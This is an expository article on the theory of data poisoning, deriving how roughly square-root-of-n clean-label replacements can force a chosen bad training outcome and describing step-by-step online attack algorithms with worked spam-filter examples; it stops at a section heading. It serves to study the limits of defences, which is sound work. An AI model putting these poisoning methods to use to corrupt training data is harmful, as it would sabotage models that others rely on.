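# Forcing a chosen training outcome by replacing a limited number of training samples

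## Training as a random process and what the adversary may change

In data poisoning, an attacker alters a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves in a way that suits the attacker. The attacker does not change the training program or the inputs the model receives in use. Theorists have studied this kind of tampering since 1985, when the computer scientist Leslie Valiant considered learners whose examples an adversary can partly corrupt. A year earlier, he had proposed what became the standard mathematical model of learning.

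Much of the work since then measures the model's average loss of accuracy. But a training set is a random sample, and even without tampering it occasionally produces a bad model by chance. A narrower question, with a rather different answer, is how many samples an adversary must replace to make such an outcome nearly certain. The number depends on the size of the data set, how likely the outcome was without tampering, and how sure the adversary wants to be.

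### Samples, a learner and a bad event

An honest training set consists of n samples drawn independently from one distribution, each an input x with its label. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, assume a rule c that gives every input its true label, so the training set is a list T = ((x₁, c(x₁)), …, (xₙ, c(xₙ))). A learner L turns the list into a model, h = L(T). Many real training methods also use random numbers of their own, but suppose for now that the learner is deterministic, meaning that the same list always gives the same model. All the chance in the outcome then comes from the draw of the samples.

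The bad event B is any yes-or-no property that the adversary wants the model to have. Its starting probability μ is the probability that L(T) has this property when nobody interferes. Equivalently, if S is the set of all training sets that lead to a model with this property, μ is the probability that an untampered T is in S.

A crude mail filter is an example. Suppose 60% of mail is legitimate and 40% is spam. The learner draws 101 labelled messages, ignores everything except the labels, and outputs a model that gives every future message the majority label. Usually the majority is "legitimate", and the model is wrong on the 40% of mail that is spam. The bad event is that the model labels everything spam, which requires at least 51 spam messages in the sample. The expected number is 40.4, and the binomial distribution gives the bad event a probability of μ ≈ 2%.

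### Three bad events

One bad event is that the model's error exceeds a limit. The error, or risk, is the probability that the model mislabels a fresh input from the same distribution as the training data. No learner can guarantee a low error, because the training sample may be unrepresentative. Valiant's "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning therefore requires only that the learner output a model with error at most ε ("approximately") with at least a stated probability, called the confidence ("probably"). *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) informally defines a class of rules as PAC learnable if some learner, given enough samples, reaches arbitrarily small error with high probability on every distribution that a rule in the class fits perfectly.

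So if B is the event "error above ε", the confidence is 1 − μ, and an adversary who forces B destroys the confidence without changing the error limit ε. (Textbooks often write the confidence as 1 − δ, but below, δ is the probability that the attack fails.) The mail filter is not a full PAC learner, because its error can never fall below 40%, but with ε set at 50% its confidence is about 98%. Increasing the sample to 1,001 messages lowers μ to less than one in a billion, and a typical sample is then about 100 spam messages short of a spam majority.

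In instance-targeted poisoning, the adversary instead wants the model to err on a single input, such as a particular invoice that the filter should let through. The bad event is an error on that input, and μ is its probability over the draw of the training set. High PAC confidence does not ensure that μ is small. A learner can keep its overall error below 0.1% in practically every run and still mislabel that invoice in one run out of five.

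The event does not have to be an error. Mahloujifar and colleagues remark that their proof covers any undesired property of the model. For the attack to run in reasonable time, *Polynomial-time targeted attacks on coin tossing for any number of corruptions* (Etesami, Gao and colleagues, 2021) also requires that the adversary can efficiently test whether a given model has the property. For the mail filter all these events coincide, because a model that calls everything spam has an error of 60%, is wrong about the invoice and has the property of calling everything spam. For richer learners the events differ, and each has its own μ.

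### Replacements and budgets

A replacement swaps one training sample for another that the adversary chooses, so the training set keeps its size. The Hamming distance between two training sets of the same size is the number of positions in which they differ. An adversary with budget k turns any training set T into a poisoned set T′ at Hamming distance at most k from T. An adversary with average budget k may sometimes exceed distance k, as long as the expected distance is at most k. The attack forces the bad event with failure allowance δ if L(T′) has the property with probability at least 1 − δ.

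In the mail filter, a sample with X spam messages is 51 − X replacements away from a bad training set, or none if X is already 51 or more. Working this out over the binomial distribution gives:

| Budget k | Probability that the filter calls everything spam |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 2% |
| 10 | about 49% |
| 20 | about 98% |
| 51 | 100% |

Under a fixed budget, an adversary needs many replacements to guarantee success because a sample might, in principle, contain no spam at all. Under an average budget, the adversary needs far fewer. It can always succeed by making exactly as many replacements as each sample requires, which is about 10.6 on average.

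The same reasoning works for any deterministic learner, from a majority vote to a large neural network. If the adversary sees all of T and has unlimited computing power, the attack succeeds exactly when T lies within Hamming distance k of the region S. The best possible success rate is therefore the probability that an honest draw of T lands within k replacements of S, which depends on the learner only through S.

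Mahloujifar and colleagues study only attacks whose replacement samples carry their true labels, so checking labels cannot expose the adversary. They call such attacks "plausible"; other authors call them "clean-label". In the mail filter example, the adversary replaces a legitimate message with a real spam message, marked as spam. Inspecting the poisoned set message by message would reveal nothing wrong, since its only flaw is that it is no longer a random sample.

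### What the adversary knows

An offline adversary sees the whole training set before changing any of it. An online adversary sees the samples one at a time and must decide whether to replace each one without knowing the later ones. In the mail filter example, either adversary can raise the final spam count by k, since the online one can replace the first k legitimate messages with spam. But the online adversary can't tell in advance whether its replacements will matter, so it wastes some on training sets that would have produced a bad model anyway, or that would still produce a good one after k replacements.

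In the proofs, both adversaries know the learner, the distribution and the labelling rule c, and in instance-targeted poisoning they also know the test input. These assumptions are sensible for a theorem about the limits of any defence, because a defence should not rely on the attacker's ignorance. They are much less realistic for an outsider who posts text on the internet and hopes that somebody trains on it.

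Such an outsider also adds samples rather than replacing them. Gao and colleagues define separate adversaries who replace samples, flip labels, add samples, remove samples, or both add and remove them. Take a typical draw for the mail filter, with 40 spam messages and 61 legitimate ones. Eleven replacements produce a spam majority. So do eleven flipped labels, though the flipped labels are false. An adversary who can only add spam needs 22 messages, and one who can only delete legitimate mail needs 22 deletions. Gao and colleagues note that removing k samples and then adding k is essentially the same power as making k replacements, except that replacing must preserve the size of the set. The two-to-one ratio of additions to replacements is specific to the majority learner, and other learners may have different ratios. Comparing budgets across papers therefore requires checking what each paper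 counts.

### The same problem as a coin toss

Cryptographers have studied this problem as collective coin tossing, in which n parties who do not trust one another want to agree on a random bit. Party i broadcasts a message wᵢ in round i, and after round n everyone computes the bit b = f(w₁, …, wₙ). An adversary who prefers b = 1 may overwrite up to k of the messages. The question is how far the adversary can raise the probability of b = 1 above μ, its value without an adversary.

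Almost any random process hides a coin toss of this sort, as Haitner and Karidi-Heller (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip*, point out, so long as it has a yes-or-no outcome that is not settled in advance. Training is such a process. The translation goes line by line:

| Coin tossing | Training |
|---|---|
| Message wᵢ of party i | The i-th training sample, or a whole batch from one contributor |
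| The function f | Train the model, then check whether it has the bad property |
| b = 1 | The bad event B |
| Honest probability of b = 1 | Starting probability μ |
| Overwriting k messages | k replacements |

An attack that works on every coin-tossing protocol therefore works on every deterministic learner. Etesami, Gao and colleagues observe that their adversary only sends messages that an honest party might have sent. In training, these messages are samples that the true distribution could have produced, so their labels are correct.

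In the majority protocol, which Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial analysed in the 1980s, each party tosses a fair coin and the group announces the majority. It is the same as the majority learner in the mail filter example with spam at 50%. As Etesami, Gao and colleagues explain in their conference slides, k replacements can change the count of ones by at most k, even if the adversary waits until the end, so the attack fails whenever the honest count is more than k short of a majority. With 101 fair coins, five replacements raise the probability of a one from 50% to about 84%, and ten raise it to about 98%. The typical spread of the count for n coins is about √n/2, which explains the square root in the main bound.

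A poisoner needs a particular outcome, so a coin-tossing attack that can force *some* value of the bit, without a choice of which, is not enough. Haitner and Karidi-Heller's attack has this limitation, and they show by an example that it is unavoidable in their model. Suppose each of n parties sends a 0 with probability 1/n and a 1 otherwise, and the output bit b is 1 only if nobody sends a 0. If every party is honest, b = 1 with probability about 37%. An adversary who must take over a party *before* seeing its message cannot raise this above about 61%, even by taking over half the parties.

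If the adversary sees each message first, it only has to overwrite the 0s, and there is on average one in the whole run. In training, the bad event might be that the training set contains no example of some rare kind, and an adversary that sees the samples can replace the rare ones. This is why the online adversary defined above sees the current sample before deciding whether to replace it.

The coin-tossing model is also more general than independent sampling, because a party may react to what earlier parties have said. Step i draws wᵢ from a distribution that depends on the final values of steps 1 to i − 1, including any that the adversary has overwritten. The adversary then keeps or replaces wᵢ, and only replacements count against the budget. For example, in a majority vote among reviewers who can read earlier reviews, one forged early review may sway a dozen honest ones but counts as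 only one replacement. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, extended their online attack to such processes with almost no change to the proof, and the adversary can still choose the direction freely. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, work in the same general setting.

### Forcing an event and raising the average error

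*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two main noise models in Valiant's line of research. Under malicious noise at rate η, the adversary gains control of each sample independently with probability η. Under "nasty" noise, the adversary sees the whole data set before choosing which samples to corrupt. The number of samples it corrupts is random, with mean ηn. Apart from that random number, nasty noise is the same as the offline replacing adversary, and *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) accordingly classes it as poisoning.

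In these models, the learner's goal is a low overall error, and the damage to it stays proportional to the noise rate η. Under mild conditions, a deterministic rule cannot guarantee an error below 2η against nasty noise. But Blanc and colleagues recall that, for any PAC-learnable class, a brute-force search for the rule that agrees with the most samples achieves an error of order η, given enough computing time.

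With a million samples and 3,100 replacements, η is 0.31% and the floor on the error is 0.62%, which few users would notice. But if a deterministic learner mislabels the invoice in one honest run out of a hundred, 3,100 correctly labelled replacements are enough to make it do so with 99% probability, by the square-root bound of Mahloujifar and colleagues.

Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody explain that the two results are compatible because the defences limit the model's risk, whereas the attack raises the probability of one yes-or-no property. If a learner keeps its error under 1% in all but a vanishing share of runs, the event "error above 1%" is so improbable that the adversary has almost nothing to amplify. This limit on overall error does not guarantee how the model will classify the invoice.

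## Why about √n replacements are enough

Let S be the region of training sets that lead to the bad event, and suppose we know only that S has probability μ. The budget that an offline adversary with unlimited computing power needs then depends on how far a typical training set can be from S.

When the samples are independent, almost every draw lies within a distance of order √n of S, whatever S looks like, even though two training sets can differ in all n samples. Talagrand (1994), in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces*, describes this phenomenon, called concentration of measure, roughly as follows: in a space built from many independent components, if a set has at least half the probability, most points are close to it. Talagrand thinks everyday geometric intuition works only up to three dimensions, whereas a training set of a million samples is a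 point in a space with a million coordinates. Mahloujifar and colleagues applied the phenomenon to poisoning. Their region S may have a probability far below one half, but this adds surprisingly little to the distance.

### From McDiarmid's inequality to a budget

Let f(T) be the Hamming distance from T to the nearest training set in S, so that f(T) = 0 when T is already in S. Changing one sample of T changes f(T) by at most 1. For any function of n independent samples with this property, McDiarmid's inequality limits how often the function strays from its average E f. For every t ≥ 0,

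P(f ≤ E f − t) ≤ e^(−2t²/n)  and  P(f ≥ E f + t) ≤ e^(−2t²/n).

To see why, we can draw the samples one at a time and, after each one, compute the expected final distance given the samples so far. This running expectation starts at E f and ends at f(T). Each new sample changes it by a random amount D that averages zero. Because one sample affects the distance by at most 1, D lies in an interval of length 1, so by Hoeffding's lemma the average of e^(sD) is at most e^(s²/8) for any number s. Over n steps, the average of e^(s(f − E f)) is therefore at most e^(ns²/8). By Markov's inequality, f exceeds its average by t or more with probability at most e^(ns²/8 − st), and choosing s = 4t/n makes this e^(−2t²/n). The same argument gives the same bound on the probability that f falls below its average by t or more.

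The first step towards the budget uses the lower tail backwards. We know that f = 0 with probability μ. If the average distance were very large, a distance of zero would be an extreme deviation, and it would have to be rarer than μ. Setting t = E f gives μ ≤ e^(−2(E f)²/n), and solving for the average,

E f ≤ √(n ln(1/μ)/2).

The second step uses the upper tail. The distance exceeds its average by √(n ln(1/δ)/2) or more with probability at most δ. So all but a share δ of honest training sets lie within

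k = √(n ln(1/μ)/2) + √(n ln(1/δ)/2)

replacements of S. The adversary looks at T, swaps it for the nearest member of S if that takes at most k replacements, and otherwise leaves it alone. This forces the bad event with confidence 1 − δ. (The proof establishes only that suitable replacements exist; finding them in reasonable time is a separate problem.)

In the mail filter example, with 101 messages and μ ≈ 2%, the first step gives an upper bound of about 14 on the average distance, and the true average is 10.6. With 20 replacements, the filter marks everything as spam about 98% of the time, while the formula gives 28. The formula gives a higher number because μ is the only information about the filter that it uses.

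The proof requires a deterministic learner and independent samples, although the samples need not come from the same distribution. If they arrive in correlated batches, n must be the number of batches. Suppose 10,000 independent contributors supply 100 related samples each. With μ = δ = 1%, the formula gives 304 contributors to control, which means up to 30,400 samples, or 3% of the data. For a million independent samples, it gives 3,035 samples, or 0.3%.

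### How the budget grows

The table lists the budget for several data sets, rounded up to whole samples.

| Starting probability μ | Failure allowance δ | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 | n = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 215 | 2,146 | 21,460 |
| 1% | 50% | 211 | 2,107 | 21,062 |
| 1% | 1% | 304 | 3,035 | 30,349 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 415 | 4,146 | 41,457 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 526 | 5,257 | 52,566 |
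| 1 in a trillion | 1% | 524 | 5,235 | 52,344 |

For a data set 100 times as large, the adversary needs a budget only ten times as large. With μ = δ = 1%, the adversary must replace 3% of ten thousand samples, 0.3% of a million and 0.03% of a hundred million. So if μ stays the same as the data set grows, collecting more data makes the attack harder for an adversary limited by the number of samples it can replace, and easier for one limited by the share. For many bad events, μ falls as n grows, which changes the comparison, as shown below.

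The budget grows slowly as the starting probability μ falls, because it depends on μ only through the square root of ln(1/μ). Lowering μ from 1% to one in a trillion makes the event ten billion times less likely, but ln(1/μ) grows only sixfold and its square root by a factor of about 2.4. The second term of the formula does not change, so at a million samples the budget rises from 3,035 to 5,235 replacements. Demanding more certainty raises the budget just as slowly, because δ enters the formula in the same way as μ.

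The adversary needs even fewer replacements if the budget limits the average number rather than the maximum. The average needed is E f, which is at most the first term. With a million samples and μ = 1%, that is at most about 1,518 replacements.

### Talagrand's bound and the two-step bound

Mahloujifar and colleagues use McDiarmid's inequality only for the average budget. For a fixed budget they use an inequality of Talagrand's,

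P(f ≥ k) ≤ (1/μ) e^(−k²/n),

which leads to k = √(n ln(1/(μδ))). To compare this with the two-step budget, write a = ln(1/μ) and b = ln(1/δ) and square both. The two-step budget squared is n((a + b)/2 + √(ab)), and theirs is n(a + b). The difference is n(√a − √b)²/2, which is never negative, so the two-step bound is never larger. The two agree exactly when μ = δ, which is why both give 3,035 for a million samples and 1% each. With μ = 1% and δ = 50%, the two-step bound is 2,107 and the other is 2,302. The saving can never exceed 29%.

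Talagrand proves the inequality differently, by induction on the number of coordinates. He first shows that the average of e^(sf) is at most (1/μ) e^(s²n/4). Each step of the induction reduces to an inequality about a single coordinate, and the worst case is a coordinate that behaves like a fair coin. Markov's inequality with s = 2k/n then gives the result.

The same paper also contains the sharper bound. Talagrand replaces the factor 1/μ by a power of it and obtains, for any α > 0,

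P(f ≥ k) ≤ μ^(−α) exp(−2αk²/((α + 1)n)).

With α = 1, this is the inequality that Mahloujifar and colleagues use. With the best α for each k, it becomes the two-step bound, which Talagrand notes is exactly the best bound anyone had proved by the running-expectation method. At the two-step budget, the best α is √(b/a), which equals 1 when μ = δ.

Information theorists know this result as the blowing-up lemma, which Ahlswede, Gács and Körner first proved in the 1970s. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) derives the same sum of two square roots by a method that goes back to Katalin Marton and shows why the two terms add. Marton's inequality bounds the average number of samples one has to change to turn an honest random training set into a random member of a region with probability p. If the two draws are paired well, √(n ln(1/p)/2)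 changes are enough on average.

This applies to both S and the region R of training sets more than k replacements away from S, which has probability ρ. Converting a draw from R into an honest draw takes at most √(n ln(1/ρ)/2) changes on average, and converting that into a draw from S takes at most √(n ln(1/μ)/2). Every path from R to S has more than k changes, so k is smaller than the sum of these two bounds. If k is the budget in the formula, then ρ is below δ. The argument treats S and R alike, so μ and δ are interchangeable in the formula.

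### Lost confidence and errors on a chosen input

Suppose a PAC learner has confidence 1 − μ when no samples are replaced. An adversary who replaces at most k samples in any run can reduce that confidence to at most δ, and one who replaces √(n ln(1/μ)/2) samples on average can reduce it to zero. For example, if a learner trained on a million samples keeps its error below 5% in 99% of honest runs, an adversary can reduce that to at most 1% of runs by replacing 3,035 well-chosen samples.

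If the bad event is instead an error on a chosen input, the same k raises its probability from μ to at least 1 − δ. An adversary limited only in its average number of replacements can make the error certain. Mahloujifar and colleagues state an average of √(n ln(1/μ)) for this, but their argument for the confidence result also applies here and gives the smaller √(n ln(1/μ)/2).

Each input has its own region S, and the replacements that make the learner fail on one invoice may have no effect on the next. The theorem therefore does not guarantee a single poisoned training set that makes the learner fail on many inputs at once. It also does not apply to an input on which no possible training set makes the learner fail, because then μ = 0 and there is nothing to amplify.

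In both cases, the adversary needs only correctly labelled samples. The proof treats a training set as a list of n inputs, and the rule c supplies the labels afterwards, so every list in S and every poisoned set the adversary produces has true labels. One can also restrict S to lists that honest sampling could have produced, because this leaves its probability unchanged. The adversary then uses only samples that could have appeared without an attack, though perhaps very rarely.

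The original papers contain a few slips, none of which affects the theorems. In their proof for lost confidence, Mahloujifar and colleagues equate the honest confidence with the probability of the bad region, when it is 1 minus that probability. The proof then ends with an attacked confidence of *at least* 1 − δ, where the theorem correctly has *at most* δ. (They write δ for the starting probability and γ for the failure allowance.) The last line of the average-budget part also contains the logarithm of the error limit ε where the logarithm of the starting probability belongs. In 2019, Etesami and colleagues summarised the attack as raising the probability of a bad model to at least δ, but it should be at least 1 − δ, as in their own main theorem. With δ = 1%, the correct guarantee is at least 99%, rather than at least 1%.

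### When the budget becomes a constant share of the data

The share of data the adversary must replace shrinks as n grows only if μ does not fall too quickly. If μ and δ fall no faster than a fixed power of 1/n, the budget is √n times a factor that grows like √(ln n). With a million samples, μ = 1/n and δ = 1%, the budget is 4,146 replacements.

If μ is exponentially small, with μ = e^(−cn) for a constant c, the first term of the formula becomes n√(c/2), which is a constant share of the data. For a million samples, a budget of 1% covers events with a starting probability as low as e^(−200), or about 10^(−87), and a budget of 10% covers events down to e^(−20,000). If μ shrinks more slowly than any exponential in n, the budget is still a vanishing share of the data as n grows, as Mahloujifar and colleagues note.

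Exponentially small probabilities are common. With spam at 40% of mail, the majority filter labels everything spam with probability roughly e^(−0.0204n) for large n. The formula then gives an average budget of about 10.1% of the data. This bound is almost exact, because the adversary must replace about 10% of the data to raise the spam share from 40% to 50%. For a million messages, that is about 100,000 replacements.

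The same holds for lost confidence. If a learner's chance of exceeding the error limit falls exponentially with n, the number of replacements the theorem gives for destroying its confidence is a fixed share of the data, however large the data set. This need not be true of errors on a chosen input. As Mahloujifar and colleagues point out, the usual PAC arguments do not push the average error below some power of 1/n. When n is a million, these arguments do not rule out inputs with μ around one in a million, and forcing an error on one of those takes a few thousand replacements. But they do not show that a particular input has so high a μ, so an adversary would have to estimate it.

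The same threshold is useful outside machine learning. *A strong converse for stabilizer codes over Pauli channels* (Tomamichel, 2026) applies the two-step bound to a family of quantum error-correcting codes. (According to Tomamichel, the AI model Claude found the proof and wrote the paper under Tomamichel's supervision.) The n independent components are the errors on individual qubits, and S is the set of error patterns that the decoder can correct. If S is not exponentially improbable, changing the errors on a small share of the qubits is enough to move nearly every error pattern into S. The proof uses this to show that codes transmitting above a certain rate have an exponentially small probability of success.

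For regions this improbable, the square-root formula is still a valid upper bound, but its constant may not be the best possible. *Exact Exponents for Concentration and Isoperimetry in Product Polish Spaces* (2022) studies regions of any probability and sharpens Talagrand's inequality.

### How tight the formula is

A learner that counts labels is a good test of the formula because the number of replacements needed can be calculated exactly. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and a variant of the majority filter trains on a million messages. It labels everything spam only if the sample contains at least 501,163 spam messages, which happens in 1% of unaltered samples. To force this outcome with 99% confidence, the adversary must succeed on all but the 1% of samples with the least spam, which contain fewer than about 498,837 spam messages. The gap is about 2,326 messages, and each replacement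 adds at most one spam message, so about 2,326 replacements are necessary and sufficient. The formula gives 3,035.

No bound that holds for every deterministic learner can therefore go below 2,326 at these settings. The formula is at most 30% above the best possible bound, and the gap narrows as μ and δ become small:

| μ and δ (both) | Replacements the counting learner requires, n = 1,000,000 | Formula | Excess |
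|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,282 | 2,146 | 67% |
| 1% | 2,326 | 3,035 | 30% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3,719 | 4,292 | 15% |
| 1 in a million | 4,753 | 5,257 | 11% |
| 1 in a billion | 5,998 | 6,438 | 7% |

About √n replacements are enough because the number of ones among n fair bits is approximately normal, with a standard deviation of √n/2. A normal variable has a small probability μ of landing more than about √(2 ln(1/μ)) standard deviations above its mean. Multiplying this by √n/2 gives √(n ln(1/μ)/2), the first term of the formula. The second term comes from δ in the same way. For large μ and δ this approximation is poor, and the formula gives more replacements than necessary. If μ = δ = 50%, the adversary doesn't need to replace anything, yet the formula gives 1,178 replacements.

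*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) does this calculation for an attack that changes bits of a test input instead of the training data. The mathematics is the same because the inputs are strings of n fair bits and S is the set of strings that the model mislabels. Direct calculation for strings of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 bits shows that about 2.34√n changes raise the error from 1% to 99%. (The limiting constant is about 2.326, which the paper rounds up.) For every n, the paper proves a bound of 3.04√n, which comes from the same two-term formula.

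Their proof relies on Harper's theorem. *Random noise increases Kolmogorov complexity and Hausdorff dimension* (Posobin and Shen, 2018) explains that, among all sets with a given number of bit strings, the theorem says a Hamming ball, which contains all strings within some distance of a centre, has the smallest neighbourhood. The counting learner's bad region is a Hamming ball centred on the all-spam string. So if the samples amount to fair bits, no other learner with the same μ takes a larger budget to attack, apart from rounding.

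Real training samples are much richer than fair bits, and Harper's theorem does not cover them. Talagrand asked whether the sharper estimate for fair bits holds for all product spaces, and suggested that fair bits are intuitively the worst case. Less balanced samples make a counting learner easier to attack. If only 1% of mail is spam, the spam count in a million messages has a standard deviation of about 100, compared with 500 if half the mail is spam, and moving the count from its 1st percentile to its 99th takes about 463 replacements.

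None of this affects the order of growth. Etesami and colleagues describe √(n ln(1/(μδ))) as optimal up to a constant factor. The counting learner shows why, since its outcome depends equally on every sample and each replacement changes the count by only one. A learner whose outcome depends on a few samples can fail after far fewer replacements, sometimes after just one.

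## How the replacements can be found step by step

The square-root bound guarantees that almost every honest training set has a bad one close to it, but it doesn't show how to find the bad one. The number of ways to choose which 3,035 of a million samples to replace has about 9,000 digits, even before the adversary picks the replacements. If every attack had to search this many possibilities, learners might be safe in practice, much as encryption is safe because nobody can try all the keys.

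*Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* largely rules out defences that rely on the replacements being hard to compute. It gives an attack that runs in polynomial time as long as the bad event is not too rare. A year later, Etesami and colleagues removed most of that restriction and reduced the number of replacements to within a constant factor of the best possible. Both attacks work online.

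### The running probability

Suppose the adversary has fixed the first i samples, some honest and some replaced. The running probability Mᵢ is the probability that the bad event happens if all the remaining samples are honest draws. It starts at M₀ = μ. Because the learner is deterministic, the complete training set determines whether the bad event happens, so Mₙ is either 1 or 0.

An honest sample may raise or lower the running probability, but the average change is zero, because Mᵢ₋₁ is defined as the average of Mᵢ over all honest choices of sample i. The sequence of these probabilities is therefore a Doob martingale. The adversary tries to push the probability up to 1 with few replacements.

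To estimate Mᵢ, the adversary fills the remaining n − i places with newly drawn honest samples, trains a model on the full set and checks whether the model has the bad property. After many repetitions, the share of models with the bad property approximates Mᵢ.

The adversary finds replacements in a similar way. It draws a batch of honest candidates for position i, estimates the running probability after each one, and takes the best. This search may miss a rare sample that would have worked better, but an honest draw is just as unlikely to produce that sample, and the proofs only require the best candidate to beat nearly all honest draws. Every candidate is an honest draw, so its label is correct.

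### Replacing for an absolute gain

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody fix a threshold λ and apply the following rule to each sample as it arrives:

- If some candidate would raise the running probability by at least λ, use the best candidate.
- Otherwise, if the honest sample would lower the running probability by at least λ, replace it with the best candidate.
- Otherwise, keep the honest sample.

They adapted this from an attack on coin tossing that Yael Tauman Kalai, Ilan Komargodski and Ran Raz published in 2018. When every message is a single bit, the adversary can take over any party whose bit could move the running probability far enough, without looking at the bit first. Training samples have many possible values, so the adversary has to see each one first, as in the coin toss with rare 0s: a rare sample can do great damage even when no candidate offers a gain worth a replacement. (Kalai,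 Komargodski and Raz also have an attack for longer messages, but it takes exponential time and does not let the adversary choose the outcome.)

The final value Mₙ equals μ plus the sum of all n changes. A replacement never lowers the running probability, because some possible sample always does at least as well as the average. So the attack can fail only if the kept samples lower the running probability by at least μ in total. Each kept sample moves it by less than λ, because the attacker makes a replacement whenever a rise of λ or more is possible or the actual sample would cause a fall of λ or more. The kept samples also don't tend to lower the probability, because honest changes average zero and the rule removes only large falls.

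Azuma's inequality covers exactly this situation. If n successive changes are at most λ in size and none has a negative average given what came before, their sum is −μ or lower with probability at most

e^(−μ²/(2nλ²)).

To keep this below the failure allowance δ, the adversary sets λ = μ/√(2n ln(1/δ)).

The same threshold determines the cost. Compared with honest sampling, each replacement adds at least λ to the running probability on average, and the total rise cannot exceed 1 − μ. The expected number of replacements is therefore at most

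(1 − μ)/λ = ((1 − μ)/μ) √(2n ln(1/δ)).

This calculation assumes that the adversary knows the running probability exactly. Allowing for estimation errors, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody prove a bound of (2/μ)√(n ln(2/δ)).

The budget is thus of order √n/μ. With a million samples and μ = 1%, √n/μ is 100,000. With the logarithm included, the idealised formula gives about 300,000 replacements for 99% confidence, and the proved bound gives about 460,000. Once μ drops below about 1/√n, which is 0.1% for a million samples, √n/μ exceeds n. The bound is then useless because it lets the adversary replace every sample.

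The rule measures gains and losses on a fixed scale, which causes a problem when the running probability is small. If it is 0.0001, a single kept sample can reduce it to zero, a loss of only 0.0001. A threshold small enough to prevent this makes the adversary use replacements on tiny gains throughout the rest of the run, even when the running probability is already high.

### Replacing for a relative gain

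Etesami and colleagues keep the structure of the rule but measure changes as ratios. In their algorithm, MUCIO ("MUltiplicative Conditional Influence Optimizer"), the adversary uses the best candidate if it would multiply the running probability by at least e^λ. Otherwise, the adversary replaces the honest sample only if that sample would multiply the running probability by e^(−λ) or less. For small λ, these factors are close to 1 + λ and 1 − λ.

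The running probability now never reaches zero, because the adversary always replaces an honest sample that would multiply it by 0 by making the bad event impossible. With exact running probabilities, every run therefore ends at Mₙ = 1, and only the number of replacements is uncertain.

We can bound that number by following ln(1/M), which starts at ln(1/μ) and ends at 0. Let p be the probability that the adversary makes a replacement at the current step. We claim that ln(1/M) falls by at least λp − λ²/2 on average at this step.

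If some candidate multiplies M by e^λ or more, the adversary uses it. Then p = 1 and ln(1/M) falls by at least λ, so the claim holds. In the remaining case, let R be the factor by which the honest sample would multiply M. The average of R is 1, and R is below e^λ. Now raise any value of R below e^(−λ) to e^(−λ), and call the result R′. Its average is at least 1, and ln R′ lies in an interval of length 2λ. By Hoeffding's lemma, which also gave McDiarmid's inequality,

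1 ≤ E[R′] ≤ e^(E[ln R′] + λ²/2),

so E[ln R′] ≥ −λ²/2. When the adversary replaces the sample, ln R′ is −λ, but the actual factor is at least 1, so its logarithm is higher than ln R′ by at least λ. This adds λp to the average and proves the claim.

Adding up the n steps gives

λ · E[replacements] − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/μ).

Dividing by λ shows that the expected number of replacements is at most ln(1/μ)/λ + nλ/2. A small λ makes the first term large, because each replacement may achieve little. A large λ makes the second term large, because the kept samples may do more damage that the adversary has to repair. The two terms are equal at λ = √(2 ln(1/μ)/n), which gives the smallest total:

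E[replacements] ≤ √(2n ln(1/μ)).

With a million samples and μ = 1%, λ is about 0.003, so the adversary reacts to relative changes of 0.3%. The bound is 3,035 replacements, compared with roughly 100,000 for the additive rule:

| Starting probability μ | Additive rule, √n/μ | Multiplicative rule, √(2n ln(1/μ)) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 1,178 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 2,146 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 3,035 |
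| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 3,717 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000,000,000 | 5,257 |

These figures are for n = 1,000,000, and the additive column leaves out the factor that depends on δ. The 3,035 here is an average, whereas for the offline adversary it was a fixed budget. The offline adversary's average was at most 1,518, so acting online doubles the guaranteed average.

The derivation assumes only that the honest factor R averages 1 at each step, so it also applies when later samples depend on earlier ones.

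### Five messages by hand

Suppose half of all mail is spam and the majority filter trains on five messages. It labels everything spam if at least three of them are spam, so μ = 1/2, and the formula gives λ ≈ 0.53. The adversary therefore makes sure the next message is spam if that would multiply the running probability by at least 1.69. Otherwise, it replaces a legitimate message only if keeping that message would multiply the running probability by 0.59 or less.

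Suppose the honest draws are legitimate, legitimate, spam, legitimate, legitimate.

| Message | Running probability before | If spam | If legitimate | Honest draw | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 11/16 | 5/16 | legitimate | keep (factor 0.63) |
| 2 | 5/16 | 1/2 | 1/8 | legitimate | replace (factor 0.40) |
| 3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | spam | keep (factor 1.5) |
| 4 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 | legitimate | keep (factor 0.67) |
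| 5 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | legitimate | replace (spam has factor 2) |

After two replacements, the final training set has three spam messages. No adversary could have reached three with fewer replacements, because the honest draws contained only one spam message.

The rule sometimes makes unnecessary replacements. If the last three honest draws had all been spam, the filter would have failed without any replacements, but the adversary would still have replaced the second message. Over all 32 possible draws, the rule makes 0.84 replacements on average. An offline adversary, who sees the whole set first, needs an average of 0.72. Both figures are well below the general bound of 2.63.

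The additive rule with λ = 0.2 can fail in the same example. If the first three messages are legitimate, the running probability falls from 0.5 to 0.3125, then to 0.125, then to 0. Each fall is smaller than 0.2, and so is the gain from any available replacement, so the adversary replaces nothing and the bad event becomes impossible. This happens in one run out of eight. Lowering λ to 0.1 prevents it, but the adversary then replaces any legitimate message in the first three positions with spam, making 1.5 replacements on average.

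### Fixed budgets and the abort step

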